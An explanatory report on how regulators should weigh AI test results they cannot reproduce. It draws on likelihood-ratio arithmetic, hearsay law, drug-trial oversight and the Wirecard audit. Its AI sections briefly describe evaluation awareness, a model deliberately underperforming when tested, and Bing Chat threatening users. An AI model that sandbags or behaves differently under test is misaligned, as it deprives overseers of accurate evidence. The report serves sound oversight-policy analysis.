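# How much weight oversight bodies should give to AI test results they cannot reproduce

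## What secondhand evidence is and how to weigh it

In AI oversight, secondhand evidence is a finding that the body using it did not produce and cannot reproduce. Regulators, auditors, legislatures and government testing institutes use it. Most of it comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The model's developer usually runs the first of these tests. An oversight body relies on a finding when it uses it to make a decision, and the body remains responsible for that decision.

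The US Federal Reserve faced a decision of this sort in April 2026. Anthropic had said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, excelled at finding security weaknesses in software, and had released it to a select group of banks and other institutions. Officials at the Fed and the Treasury decided to call in the chief executives of the top US banks and warn them of a major cybersecurity risk. The Fed then went at least three months without access to the model, according to the news report *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, reported that the Canadian regulator also emailed a warning about the model to bank technology chiefs in April.

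Neither regulator could comfortably wait for better evidence. If officials kept quiet and the claim about the model was sound, attackers might find the weaknesses before the banks did. But warning the banks about an exaggerated claim would lead them to spend money and staff time on a smaller threat than the one described.

### How a finding reaches its reader

A finding passes through several stages before an official sees it. Someone chooses a model, gives it a test, keeps a raw record of what it did, turns that record into a score and writes a report based on the score. Someone else may then summarise the report. The official often sees only the report or the summary.

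The model that was tested may differ from the one customers use, because developers retrain their models, give them new tools and change their safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add in *Declare and Justify* that testers who want to know what a determined misuser could achieve may need more access than the public gets, such as a version without safety training and the freedom to train it further.

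Barnett and Thiergart also describe how a test for dangerous abilities normally works. The testers list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer holds back the release or deals with the risk first. If it fails, everyone assumes the model is safe enough. That assumption is justified only if the list of harms is complete, because testers don't test for harms they haven't thought of. Success at the proxy task must also be necessary for causing the real harm, or a model may fail the test and still be dangerous. The testers also have to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation), and the model must not behave differently because it recognises a test (evaluation awareness).

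Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for models acting on their own. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend the assumptions, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate. This standard is severe. By their own account, many of the assumptions could not be justified in 2024, so a regulator who applied it strictly would have stopped a great deal of AI development. It is easier to accept their narrower point that a clean result, without an argument for the assumptions behind it, shows little beyond how the model performed on those specific tests.

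The raw transcripts and logs can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool crashed, time ran out or the model refused to try. All of these count as failures in the score, so a reader who has only the score cannot tell them apart.

Claims about a test result tend to become broader as the result is reported. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. The paper finds that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such multiple-choice questions accurately. Supporting the claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences would require testing more subjects and using open-ended questions. The claim that it has general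 reasoning ability is largely unsupported, although some developers have drawn roughly that conclusion. All three claims rest on the same score, so if a summary gives only the broadest claim and omits the score, its reader cannot tell that the claim goes beyond the evidence.

A report can also mislead through selective disclosure, in which every sentence is true but the writer leaves out results that would change the reader's conclusion. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. This required no false statement, but it kept outside researchers from learning from the incident.

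The most common mistake readers make is to treat "we found no dangerous ability" as "there is no dangerous ability". Casper and colleagues recall that nine successful launches helped to persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth. They warn just as strongly against demanding too much proof before acting, because evidence about new or hard-to-measure harms is always thin at first and the companies facing regulation produce much of that evidence.

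### Kinds of secondhand evidence, and why bodies depend on it

Developer-reported evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from a good result, which also controls every stage up to and including the report. Evidence relayed by a peer body, such as another government's testing institute, carries that body's reputation, but its weight depends heavily on whether the body reran the test or only forwarded the developer's figures. If two agencies forward the same developer's result, it counts as one finding. Summarised or redacted evidence reaches the reader without some of its supporting detail. Redaction, the removal of information before others read a report, is often justified, but the reader cannot tell whether the missing passage would have changed the conclusion. A document can be all of these kinds at once, for instance when an agency circulates a shortened version of a developer's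 report.

An oversight body often cannot rerun a test because it has no access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' goodwill for access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. It adds that most of the leading models are built by firms in the United States and China, beyond the reach of UK law. Even with access, an oversight body may lack the computing power, because testing a model on long tasks can take hundreds of expensive runs.

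An oversight body may also lack the staff to repeat a test. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, partly because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while government bodies are responsible for verifying their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this arrangement as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Developers may also have sound reasons to withhold the details of a biological or hacking test, since those details could help an attacker. By the time an official asks for a repeat, the developer may have altered or withdrawn the version of the model that the testers used.

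### What a clean report is worth

How far a report should move its reader depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the report would appear if the model were dangerous divided by the probability that it would appear if the model were not. A ratio above 1 should worry the reader, and a ratio below 1 should reassure them. A report with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence because it is equally likely to appear either way. Multiplying the old odds that the model is dangerous by the ratio gives the new odds.

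Suppose that, before any test, a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. Among 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and the test catches 160 of them and misses 40. It wrongly flags 40 of the 800 harmless models and passes 760. If developers report every result truthfully, 800 models receive clean reports, and 40 of those (5%) are dangerous. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is the chance of one for a dangerous model (20%) divided by the chance of one for a harmless model (95%), or about 0.21. Before the test there was one dangerous model for every 4 harmless ones. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives one dangerous model for every 19 harmless ones, which is the same 5%.

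If the developers report only half of their alarms, true and false alike, and issue clean reports for the rest, another 80 dangerous models and 20 harmless ones receive clean reports. Of the 900 models that now have clean reports, 120 are dangerous, so a clean report lowers the chance of danger only to about 13%. The result is similar for a fully candid developer whose test detects just 40% of dangerous models, where 120 of the 880 models with clean reports are dangerous, or about 14%.

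| Developer and test | Dangerous models among those with clean reports | Chance of danger after a clean report | Chance of danger after a reported alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully candid, test detects 80% | 40 of 800 | 5% | 80% |
| Reports half its alarms, test detects 80% | 120 of 900 | 13% | 80% |
| Fully candid, test detects 40% | 120 of 880 | 14% | 67% |

Someone who has only one clean report can't tell weak testing from partial concealment. An oversight body may therefore choose the wrong remedy, such as penalizing concealment when the test was poor, or requiring a better test when the developer is hiding results. A regulator who demands extra safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10% would let the model through if the testing was sound and fully reported, but stop it if the testing was weak or the results were partly concealed, even though the reports might be identical.

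A reported alarm, unlike a clean report, is just as informative when the developer hides half its alarms. Hiding half cuts the chance of a reported alarm from 80% to 40% for a dangerous model and from 5% to 2.5% for a harmless one. The ratio stays at 16, so a reported alarm still raises the chance of danger from 20% to 80%. This assumes that the developer hides true and false alarms at the same rate. If it hid mainly the true ones, its published alarms would be less informative too. If a developer would never publish an alarm, its clean reports leave the chance of danger at 20%.

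In practice nobody gives the reader a figure for candour, and the starting 20% is a judgement. Auditors use rougher categories, called assurance levels, which tie their stated confidence to how much they saw and checked.

### What courts do with hearsay

Courts have dealt with secondhand statements for centuries. In US federal law, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Judges exclude it unless an exception applies, for reasons given in the drafting committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013). Any witness may have perceived an event wrongly, remembered it wrongly or described it badly. Courts try to expose such errors by having witnesses swear an oath, appear in person and face cross-examination, but the person who made a hearsay statement has done none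 of these things. The person who wrote a developer's report usually hasn't done them for the official who reads it either.

Some hearsay is better than much live testimony, and the committee thought it would be "clear folly" to refuse all hearsay when the alternative is no evidence at all. So the law admits hearsay that arises in circumstances that make it trustworthy.

Routine business records are one such exception. The committee attributed their reliability to systematic checking, habits of precision, the firm's own dependence on the records and the duty of the people who keep them. The exception does not apply if anyone who supplied the information was acting outside the business routine. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a New York court refused to admit a police officer's record of a bystander's story because the bystander, unlike the officer, was not doing a regular job. The exception also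 fails when someone writes the record with a dispute in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a train engineer's account of a crossing accident, which the railroad wanted to use in its own defence, because the report served litigation rather than the running of trains.

By this reasoning, the logs a developer's engineers keep for their own use deserve more trust than a safety report the company writes for a regulator. But a dissenting judge in the lower court objected that hardly any grocer's account book would pass a test of motive, and some courts have accepted accident reports because a statute required them. A legal duty to report may therefore add some weight to a developer's findings, though it does not show that they are right.

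The exception for statements against interest rests on the assumption that people say things that damage themselves only if they believe them to be true. It fits the arithmetic above, in which a reported alarm kept its force under partial concealment while a clean report lost much of its force. But an apparent admission may benefit the speaker. The committee's example is a prisoner who confesses and implicates someone else to win favour with the authorities. Similarly, an AI developer's announcement that a model is dangerously good at hacking is both a warning and an advertisement for the model's capability. The bank regulators of April 2026 had reason to take Anthropic's claim seriously, but less reason than if the claim could only have hurt the company.

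English civil courts admit hearsay and then weigh it, which is closer to what an oversight body does. Under section 4 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995, judges may consider whether the party could reasonably have called the original speaker as a witness, whether the statement was made at the time of the events, and whether it passed through several people. They may also consider whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent, whether the account was edited or made for a particular purpose, and whether the way it reached the court suggests an attempt to prevent proper evaluation. *Law Sheet No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (2020), the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for coroners, adds that false motives can taint some evidence so badly that it would be dangerous to give it much weight.

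### Five questions to ask of any report

The arithmetic and the law of hearsay lead to much the same questions, which apply to drug trials and company accounts as well as to AI models.

1. Who ran the test? The answer shows who chose the methods, how skilled they were and what they stood to gain from the result.
2. What could the reader check? A reader with the raw record can catch errors that are invisible in a score, and one with access to the model can sometimes repeat the test.
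3. Who controlled disclosure? If the developer decides which results leave the building, a clean report is worth less, by an amount that the reader can seldom measure.
4. What would a falsehood cost? The cost might be a fine, a prosecution or a lost reputation, and it depends on the chance of being caught. One US appeals court admitted an unsigned newspaper story, more than 50 years old, about a fire in a county courthouse, because it found it inconceivable that a small-town reporter would have invented a fire that every neighbour could have disproved.
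5. How did the reliance turn out? Later tests, accidents or investigations sometimes show whether the finding was right. A good outcome is weak evidence by itself, since in the example above even the half-candid developer's clean reports are correct about 87% of the time.

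## Drug trials: regulators who check the company's data

A company that wants to sell a new medicine designs and pays for the clinical trials, and often hires a contractor to run them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then judge the drug largely on those trials. The agencies can't realistically repeat the trials, because each may take years and hundreds of patients, some of whom receive a placebo. Nearly everything they know about a new drug therefore comes from the company, which gains the most from approval.

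This arrangement is tolerable mainly because the regulator has some control over the trial before it starts and can inspect the records after it ends.

### How the FDA checks a trial it did not run

The checking begins before the first patient enrols. The company files a protocol, which must set out exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. The protocol names a primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeds, such as the change in patients' scores on a depression scale. Without that commitment, a company could measure many things and report whichever one came out well. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective by luck on any one measurement, it has about a 40% chance of looking effective on at least one of twenty independent measurements.

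The company must also disclose its unsuccessful trials. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* that companies register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in support of an application, and the agency lists these trials in a table. When the company applies for approval, it must report the results it obtained with the methods it had specified. Because the FDA already has the protocols, the company can't drop a trial that went badly or switch to a more favorable primary outcome without the FDA being able to tell.

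Applications to the FDA include the raw data for each patient, and the agency's statisticians use them to check the company's analysis. They can see whether the result depends on leaving out certain patients, or on how the company handled data from people who dropped out.

A reanalysis can't show that the patients existed or that a nurse took the readings. To check this, the FDA sends inspectors to a sample of clinics and contractors, where they compare the data in the application with the original medical records.

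In 2014 inspectors from the French medicines agency visited a site in Hyderabad, India, run by GVK Biosciences, a firm that runs trials for drug makers. In its studies of generic drugs, some electrocardiograms (heartbeat recordings) filed under different volunteers appeared to come from the same person, and the manipulation seemed to have gone on for at least five years. A statistician working only from the submitted files would probably have missed it, because the false readings were part of the raw data.

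The heart recordings were a safety check and had little to do with what the studies were meant to measure. But the EMA concluded that the manipulation was so systematic and involved so many staff that it cast doubt on the site's other work. In January 2015, acting on the French findings, it recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines for which companies had no adequate data from elsewhere. It had no evidence that any of them was harmful or ineffective. The companies that had hired GVK lost sales because of a contractor's conduct, which gives every drug maker a reason to watch its contractors closely.

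Lying to the FDA is a federal crime. The agency can also withdraw an approval that was based on an untrue statement, bar a doctor from running further trials, and stop reviewing a company's applications until the company shows that its data are sound. For most companies, losing a product's approval is probably a more credible threat than prison, because the FDA can withdraw approval without proving a crime in court.

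### The same trials, seen by the FDA and by doctors

Doctors usually learn about a drug from medical journals, which for a long time had none of these powers. Turner and colleagues used this difference to measure how much selective disclosure can distort a body of evidence. They obtained the FDA's internal reviews of 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004, some from the agency's website and some through colleagues who had made freedom of information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

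For each trial, they compared the FDA's verdict on the primary outcome with the result the article presented first. They classed a trial as questionable if it missed its primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones, or if the FDA considered it a failed test of the drug.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
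|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but a doctor who read every published article would have found positive results in 48 of the 51 articles, or 94%. The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's verdict all presented some favourable result as though it were the primary outcome. Nine of them left out the real primary result, and the other two gave it less prominence.

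These figures give the likelihood ratio, described in the previous section, for a favourable article. Journals presented 97% of the positive trials as positive, but also 31% of the trials that were not, a ratio of about 3.2. Of the 48 trials that journals presented as successes, 37 were, so a favourable article raised the probability that the trial had succeeded from 51% to 77%. The three articles that reported a failure were all correct. Concealment therefore made only the favourable reports less reliable, as it did for the AI developer that hides some of its alarms.

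The articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues compared effect sizes, calculated as the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation (how widely patients' results vary). The effect size was 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 across all the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

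Missing trials account for somewhat more than half of the gap. In the FDA's figures, the effect size is 0.37 for the trials that reached a journal and 0.15 for the unpublished ones. Leaving out trials therefore raised the estimate from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles presented the remaining trials raised it to 0.41. A rule that forced companies to publish every trial, but let them choose what to emphasise, would have left a good part of the problem.

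The study doesn't show whether companies held back their failed trials or journal editors turned them down. The researchers could measure the distortion only because the FDA had a complete list of trials. They note that statisticians have devised many tests for spotting selective reporting from published articles alone, but none can reliably detect it or rule it out.

### What changed after 2008

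The same group (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, using four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. They found 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, about the same proportion as before, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the 15 that failed, journals reported 7 (47%) openly. For the older drugs, the share was 11%, or 4 of 37 trials, by the update's count (3 of 36 in the 2008 paper).

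The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so the inflation had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. But the FDA chooses which doses to approve partly by which ones succeed, so this comparison leaves out many of the failures that companies had reason to hide. Four drugs are also a small sample. The researchers found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

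Public registration is a plausible cause of the improvement. The US government opened an online registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and in 2005 registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, but say lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change anyway.

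The law's penalties can't explain much of it. By the time of the update, the government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines for unreported trials uncollected, and many journals still published trials that were registered late or not at all. A company that hides a trial from the FDA risks its drug's approval, whereas one that failed to post a result publicly risked a fine that the government was not collecting.

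The drug vilazodone succeeded in two trials and failed in five, but journals published only the two successes. If each trial of a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a favourable fluke, the chance of two successes in two trials is 1 in 1,600, while the chance of at least two in seven is about 1 in 80. Journal readers couldn't tell which figure applied. The FDA had all seven results and still approved the drug in 2011. Turner and colleagues put the drug's effect size at 0.28 from the journals and 0.16 from the FDA's files. Full disclosure gave the agency the right evidence, but the agency still had to decide how much benefit to require. One can think it required too little without doubting the data in its files.

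### What a summary can hide

Two trials of desvenlafaxine, another of the newer drugs, failed on their primary outcome. The only journal article about them combined the two and reported a positive result. But when Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the method fixed in advance, the effect size was 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), which is compatible with no effect, so pooling alone does not explain the positive result.

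The planned analysis carried each dropout's last score forward to the end of the trial, but the published article used a statistical model to make up for the missing scores. Many statisticians would defend the second method, and there would be little to object to if the company had chosen it beforehand. But it was not the primary method, and using it turned two failures into a success. The article did include the individual results, starting on the fifth page of the results section, but the abstract left them out, so a doctor who read only the abstract would have come away with the wrong answer.

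Correcting the published account of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, required the underlying records. The 2001 journal article described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial from the manufacturer's own documents, including forms that doctors had filled in for individual patients. They found that paroxetine had done no better than placebo on the outcomes in the protocol, and that it had increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The original article had labelled some of the suicidal events "emotional lability". Readers who saw only that label, or a count of the patients given it, could not tell what had happened to those patients.

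The reanalysts had to use judgement when they sorted the events into categories, so their count can be disputed too. Its advantage is that another researcher with the same records can challenge it case by case.

### Europe's slower move to patient data

The EMA's assessors have worked less directly with trial data. They have relied mainly on clinical summaries and the company's study reports, in formats that do not allow further analysis, according to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*, an article on a trade website. When companies do send data on individual patients, they send it as listings in PDF files, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. An assessor can read such a listing but can't readily recalculate anything from it.

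European regulators already have the legal power to request the full data, but an assessor has to know when to use it, and a well-written summary is unlikely to prompt a request. An assessor who read only the desvenlafaxine abstract, for example, would have seen no reason to request the files.

In July 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer to submit patient data in a form that regulators can analyse. It planned to include about ten applications over two to three years. *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, an interim report, covers the first five, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some added value in having the data from the start. They mentioned insights missing from the summaries and fewer questions to send back to the company. Among those asked about inspections, 93% thought the data could help,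 for instance by identifying earlier which clinics to visit.

These are opinions about five applications, from companies that volunteered and regulators who took part. A company with something to hide would presumably not have come forward, so the pilot provides little evidence of how often patient data would expose a misleading summary. It provides better evidence of what reanalysis requires and where it helps. The regulators found that they needed more people skilled in statistical programming and biostatistics, and that detailed reanalysis was most useful for complex applications where the balance of benefit and risk was in dispute. The interim report therefore suggests simple checks for every application and deeper ones for a selected few.

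The pilot was still voluntary at the start of 2026, and EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) reports that thirteen applications had been selected by December 2025. A reform of EU medicines law, which the European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, should make the practice routine. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines, the reform enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028. A draft of the regulation that circulated during negotiations earlier in 2026 required companies seeking EU-wide approval to submit raw data electronically. It also allowed the EMA's scientific committee to consider evidence it received independently of the applicant.

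### How far the comparison with AI holds

An antidepressant trial measures whether patients' scores improve more on the drug than on a placebo, and the company then sells the same molecule for years. In AI testing, nobody has settled which outcome would show that a model could help someone build a weapon, and a developer may change the model within weeks of testing it. If the FDA's methods depend on settled outcomes and unchanging products, they will be of little use to an AI regulator.

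But registration and complete submission don't depend on either condition. To register a test, a developer only needs to write down beforehand what it will run and how it will score the results. It could file an identifier for the exact model version, the tasks, the tools and number of attempts the model will have, and the score that would count as an alarm. Afterwards it would hand over every run, including those that crashed. If it later changed the model, it would file again. The developer might still choose a poor outcome measure, but it could no longer choose one after seeing the results, as it can when deciding which benchmark scores to publish.

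Completeness would be harder to enforce for AI tests than for drug trials. A drug company generally can't give an unapproved drug to American patients without first filing its plans with the FDA, and a trial involves doctors, clinics and patients who know it took place. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers in an afternoon without telling anyone. It could privately try versions of a test until it found one that the model failed, and then register that version. A regulator would need a way to find out about the earlier runs, such as access to the developer's internal logs or protection for staff who report them. It would also have to decide which of the many tests that developers run during training belong on the register. It could sensibly start with any test that bears on a decision to release the model, whether or not the developer cites it.

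Drug companies also tend to have a stronger incentive than AI developers to test carefully. A drug company usually needs to show that its product has an effect, and careless work makes a real effect harder to detect. A developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, and a careless test is more likely to miss them, even if it was registered in advance.

When a drug trial finds no benefit, the drug may be useless or the trial may have been too poor to tell. One remedy is to give a third group of patients an established medicine. If that medicine also fails to beat the placebo, the trial probably couldn't have detected a benefit from the new drug either. Several of the trials in the 2022 update included such a group. An AI developer could similarly run its test on a model known to have the ability in question, or on a version trained to have it. If the test missed the ability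 there, a regulator should give very little weight to a clean result on the new model.

Even with this control, a test can miss an ability in the new model because a model, unlike a pill, may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The older model might show its full ability while the new one deliberately underperforms.

AI regulators could find it easier than the FDA to repeat a company's tests. Repeating a drug trial means recruiting new patients and waiting, sometimes for years. A government tester with access to the registered version of a model could repeat a random sample of the developer's runs within days, and the cost would depend mostly on computing time. The developer would have to keep that version available, which a registration rule could require.

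## Financial audits: when an auditor may rely on someone else's work

A company's managers prepare its annual accounts, and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on whether the figures are fair. The auditor did not witness the sales and does not control the banks that hold the cash, so much of its evidence comes from the company, or from banks, valuers and other audit firms. An auditor cannot keep a product off the market, as the FDA can, but it has detailed written rules on how far to rely on each kind of source.

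In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes these rules for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that conduct them. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) or national versions of them.

### How auditors rank evidence

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies or scans. The company's own records are more reliable when its controls over them are effective. The international standard, ISA 500, ranks evidence in almost the same way and also places written evidence above oral.

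These are tendencies, since an outside source can be mistaken or dishonest. Auditors need more evidence as the risk of error rises, but more evidence of the same kind doesn't make up for poor quality. Ten scans from one doubtful source are worth little more than one. Questioning the company's staff is never enough by itself. Staff may also carry out a procedure differently when they know an auditor is watching, a problem AI testers will recognise.

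The ranking is harder to apply to a document that comes from outside the company but reaches the auditor through the company. A bank statement that the company emails to its auditor looks like outside evidence, but the company could have altered it. A new paragraph of AS 1105 covers this case. It takes effect for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from an accountants' institute. Under it, the auditor must find out where the company got the file and how the company handled it, and then test either the file for changes or the controls that should have prevented them. An AI regulator could treat a contractor's test report the same way when the developer passes it on.

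### Other auditors, specialists and service firms

A large company may have subsidiaries in dozens of countries, with other firms auditing some of them. The lead auditor, who signs the opinion on the whole group, must decide how much to rely on the other firms' work.

Under American rules, the lead auditor can choose to take full responsibility for the other firm's work, in which case it must supervise that firm. RSM's *PCAOB amends requirements for audits involving other auditors* explains that supervision includes checking the firm's skill and independence, and telling it in writing about every serious risk of error identified at the subsidiary.

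Alternatively, the lead auditor can divide responsibility with the other firm under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*. The lead auditor does not supervise the other firm, but it must obtain a written statement that the firm is independent and licensed, and the firm must have stated that it followed PCAOB standards. The published opinion must name the other firm and disclose how much of the accounts it audited, for example as a percentage of assets and revenue. In the PCAOB's sample wording, the lead auditor's opinion on that part is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". If the lead auditor has doubts about the other firm, it must audit that part of the accounts itself, limit or withhold its own opinion, or resign.

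The standard applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2024). Auditors rarely divide responsibility (CPA Practice Advisor, 2022), and the international standard, ISA 600 (Revised), generally rules it out. Under that standard, the group auditor takes full responsibility and may not mention another auditor in its report unless a law requires it.

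The international rule stops a lead auditor from passing the blame to a firm that investors have never heard of. The American option shows readers exactly how much of the opinion relies on another firm's work, but it leaves that firm unsupervised. For an AI oversight body that lacks the access or staff to supervise someone else's tests, dividing responsibility openly is more honest, because claiming full responsibility would imply checks that the body could not have made.

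Companies also hire specialists, such as property valuers, whose figures end up in the accounts. Under AS 1105, the auditor has to assess the specialist's skill and whether the company could influence the result, for instance through fees or family ties. The auditor must also judge whether the specialist's assumptions and methods are reasonable, and test the data the company gave the specialist, because even a highly skilled valuer will produce a false valuation from false rental figures.

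A company may also hand a whole process, such as payroll, to a service firm with hundreds of customers. To save every customer's auditor from inspecting the same firm, one auditor examines its controls and writes a report for all of them. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and describes the tests. A customer's auditor who wants to rely on the controls normally needs a type 2 report, and must check that it covers the right months and systems. Under US rules, the customer's auditor can't cite the report as part of the basis for its own opinion, so the auditor remains fully responsible for that opinion.

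### Reasonable and limited assurance

An ordinary audit gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. The auditor states that the accounts are fair in all material respects, meaning they contain no error large enough to matter to an investor.

An auditor giving limited assurance does much less than one giving reasonable assurance, mostly asking managers questions and looking for unusual figures. The auditor then reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest a material error. That statement may be true because the accounts are sound or because the auditor looked in few places. A reader should treat it like a clean report from a test that detects only some dangerous models. Proposals for auditing AI developers use both levels of assurance.

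The level of assurance indicates how much work the auditor should have done, which may differ from how much it did. The audit firm EY gave reasonable assurance on the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, year after year. Investors learned far more from a special investigation by another firm, KPMG, even though it provided no assurance.

### The trustee accounts at Wirecard

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. It said it referred some customers to partner companies, which processed the payments and owed Wirecard a share of the fees. According to internal documents obtained by the Financial Times, three of these partners accounted for just over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

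Most of the partners' payments supposedly went to accounts that a trustee managed in Asia, rather than to Wirecard's own accounts, as security in case the partners suffered losses on Wirecard's customers. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes how Wirecard recorded this money. Each quarter the trustee issued a letter that confirmed a balance but didn't list payments in or out. Wirecard then made one entry in its books to bring its figure up to the trustee's.

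The trustee also confirmed the balances to EY, and KPMG found no difference between those confirmations and Wirecard's books. This match was no evidence that the money existed (its likelihood ratio was 1), because Wirecard took its figure from the trustee and the two would have agreed whether the accounts held a billion euros or nothing.

The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY did not check with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money from 2016 to 2018. EY gave the accounts a clean opinion in each of those years.

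### What KPMG could not verify

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019, after the newspaper questioned whether many of the partners' customers existed. KPMG applied a stricter standard of proof than an ordinary audit requires and tried to trace payments back to their origin.

KPMG had bank statements for €85 million that the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank between 2016 and 2018. For about €1 billion more, said to have gone to the trustee, it had only the trustee's letters stating the balance. Bank statements therefore supported about 8% of the money. KPMG asked for statements from the bank in Asia, but the trustee had ended its contract in late 2019 and, according to Wirecard, no longer answered enquiries.

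By then a new trustee had supposedly moved the money to two other banks. KPMG gathered several pieces of evidence that the money was at those banks, but all of it ranked low under the auditors' own rules.

| Evidence that the money existed | How KPMG received it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The old trustee's balance letters, 2016 to 2018 | Documents supplied during the investigation | They came from the trustee, not the bank, and listed no payments |
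| Account statements from the new banks | Electronic copies, in February and March 2020 | They named the new trustee and did not mention Wirecard |
| A branch employee's statement that one bank held the money for Wirecard | In person, on 4 March 2020 | It was oral, and the employee did not work in the office responsible for confirmations |
| Bank confirmations dated 16 and 17 March 2020 | Scans passed on by EY | KPMG had not received them from the banks |

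KPMG even noticed that the confirmed balances at one bank were €1,000 lower than the statements implied. The money did not exist, but KPMG received a coherent explanation for the difference: the trustee had paid in €1,000 of its own to open each account, and the bank had left this out when it confirmed Wirecard's share.

KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and their totals matched the partners' bills to within 0.017%. But the records came from a Wirecard platform and the bills came from Wirecard's partners, so the match could not show that any shopper had paid. KPMG planned to ask a sample of merchants and to look for matching payments into the trust accounts, but had done neither when it reported in April 2020.

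Wirecard delivered some documents months late. Others arrived in the last week of the investigation, too late for KPMG to check whether they were genuine. Almost all the documents were electronic copies. Wirecard also submitted an unfinished draft of an expert opinion defending its treatment of the trustee accounts as cash. KPMG noted that the expert's factual assumptions differed from its own, which is the weakness that the rules on specialists address. KPMG asked the management board to sign a final letter vouching for the information it had provided, but the board never did.

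KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the disputed revenue existed. Wirecard announced to investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of falsified accounts (Wirecard, 2020). Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) went further and described the revenue as verified to the standard of an annual audit. An investor who read only these summaries would have mistaken a failure to find evidence of falsification for confirmation that the revenue existed.

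The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reported that police had found forged papers among the evidence that KPMG and EY both received. The papers concerned a €50 million payment that had supposedly come from one of the trustee accounts in 2018. The former head of accounting admitted the forgery but denied taking part in the wider fraud.

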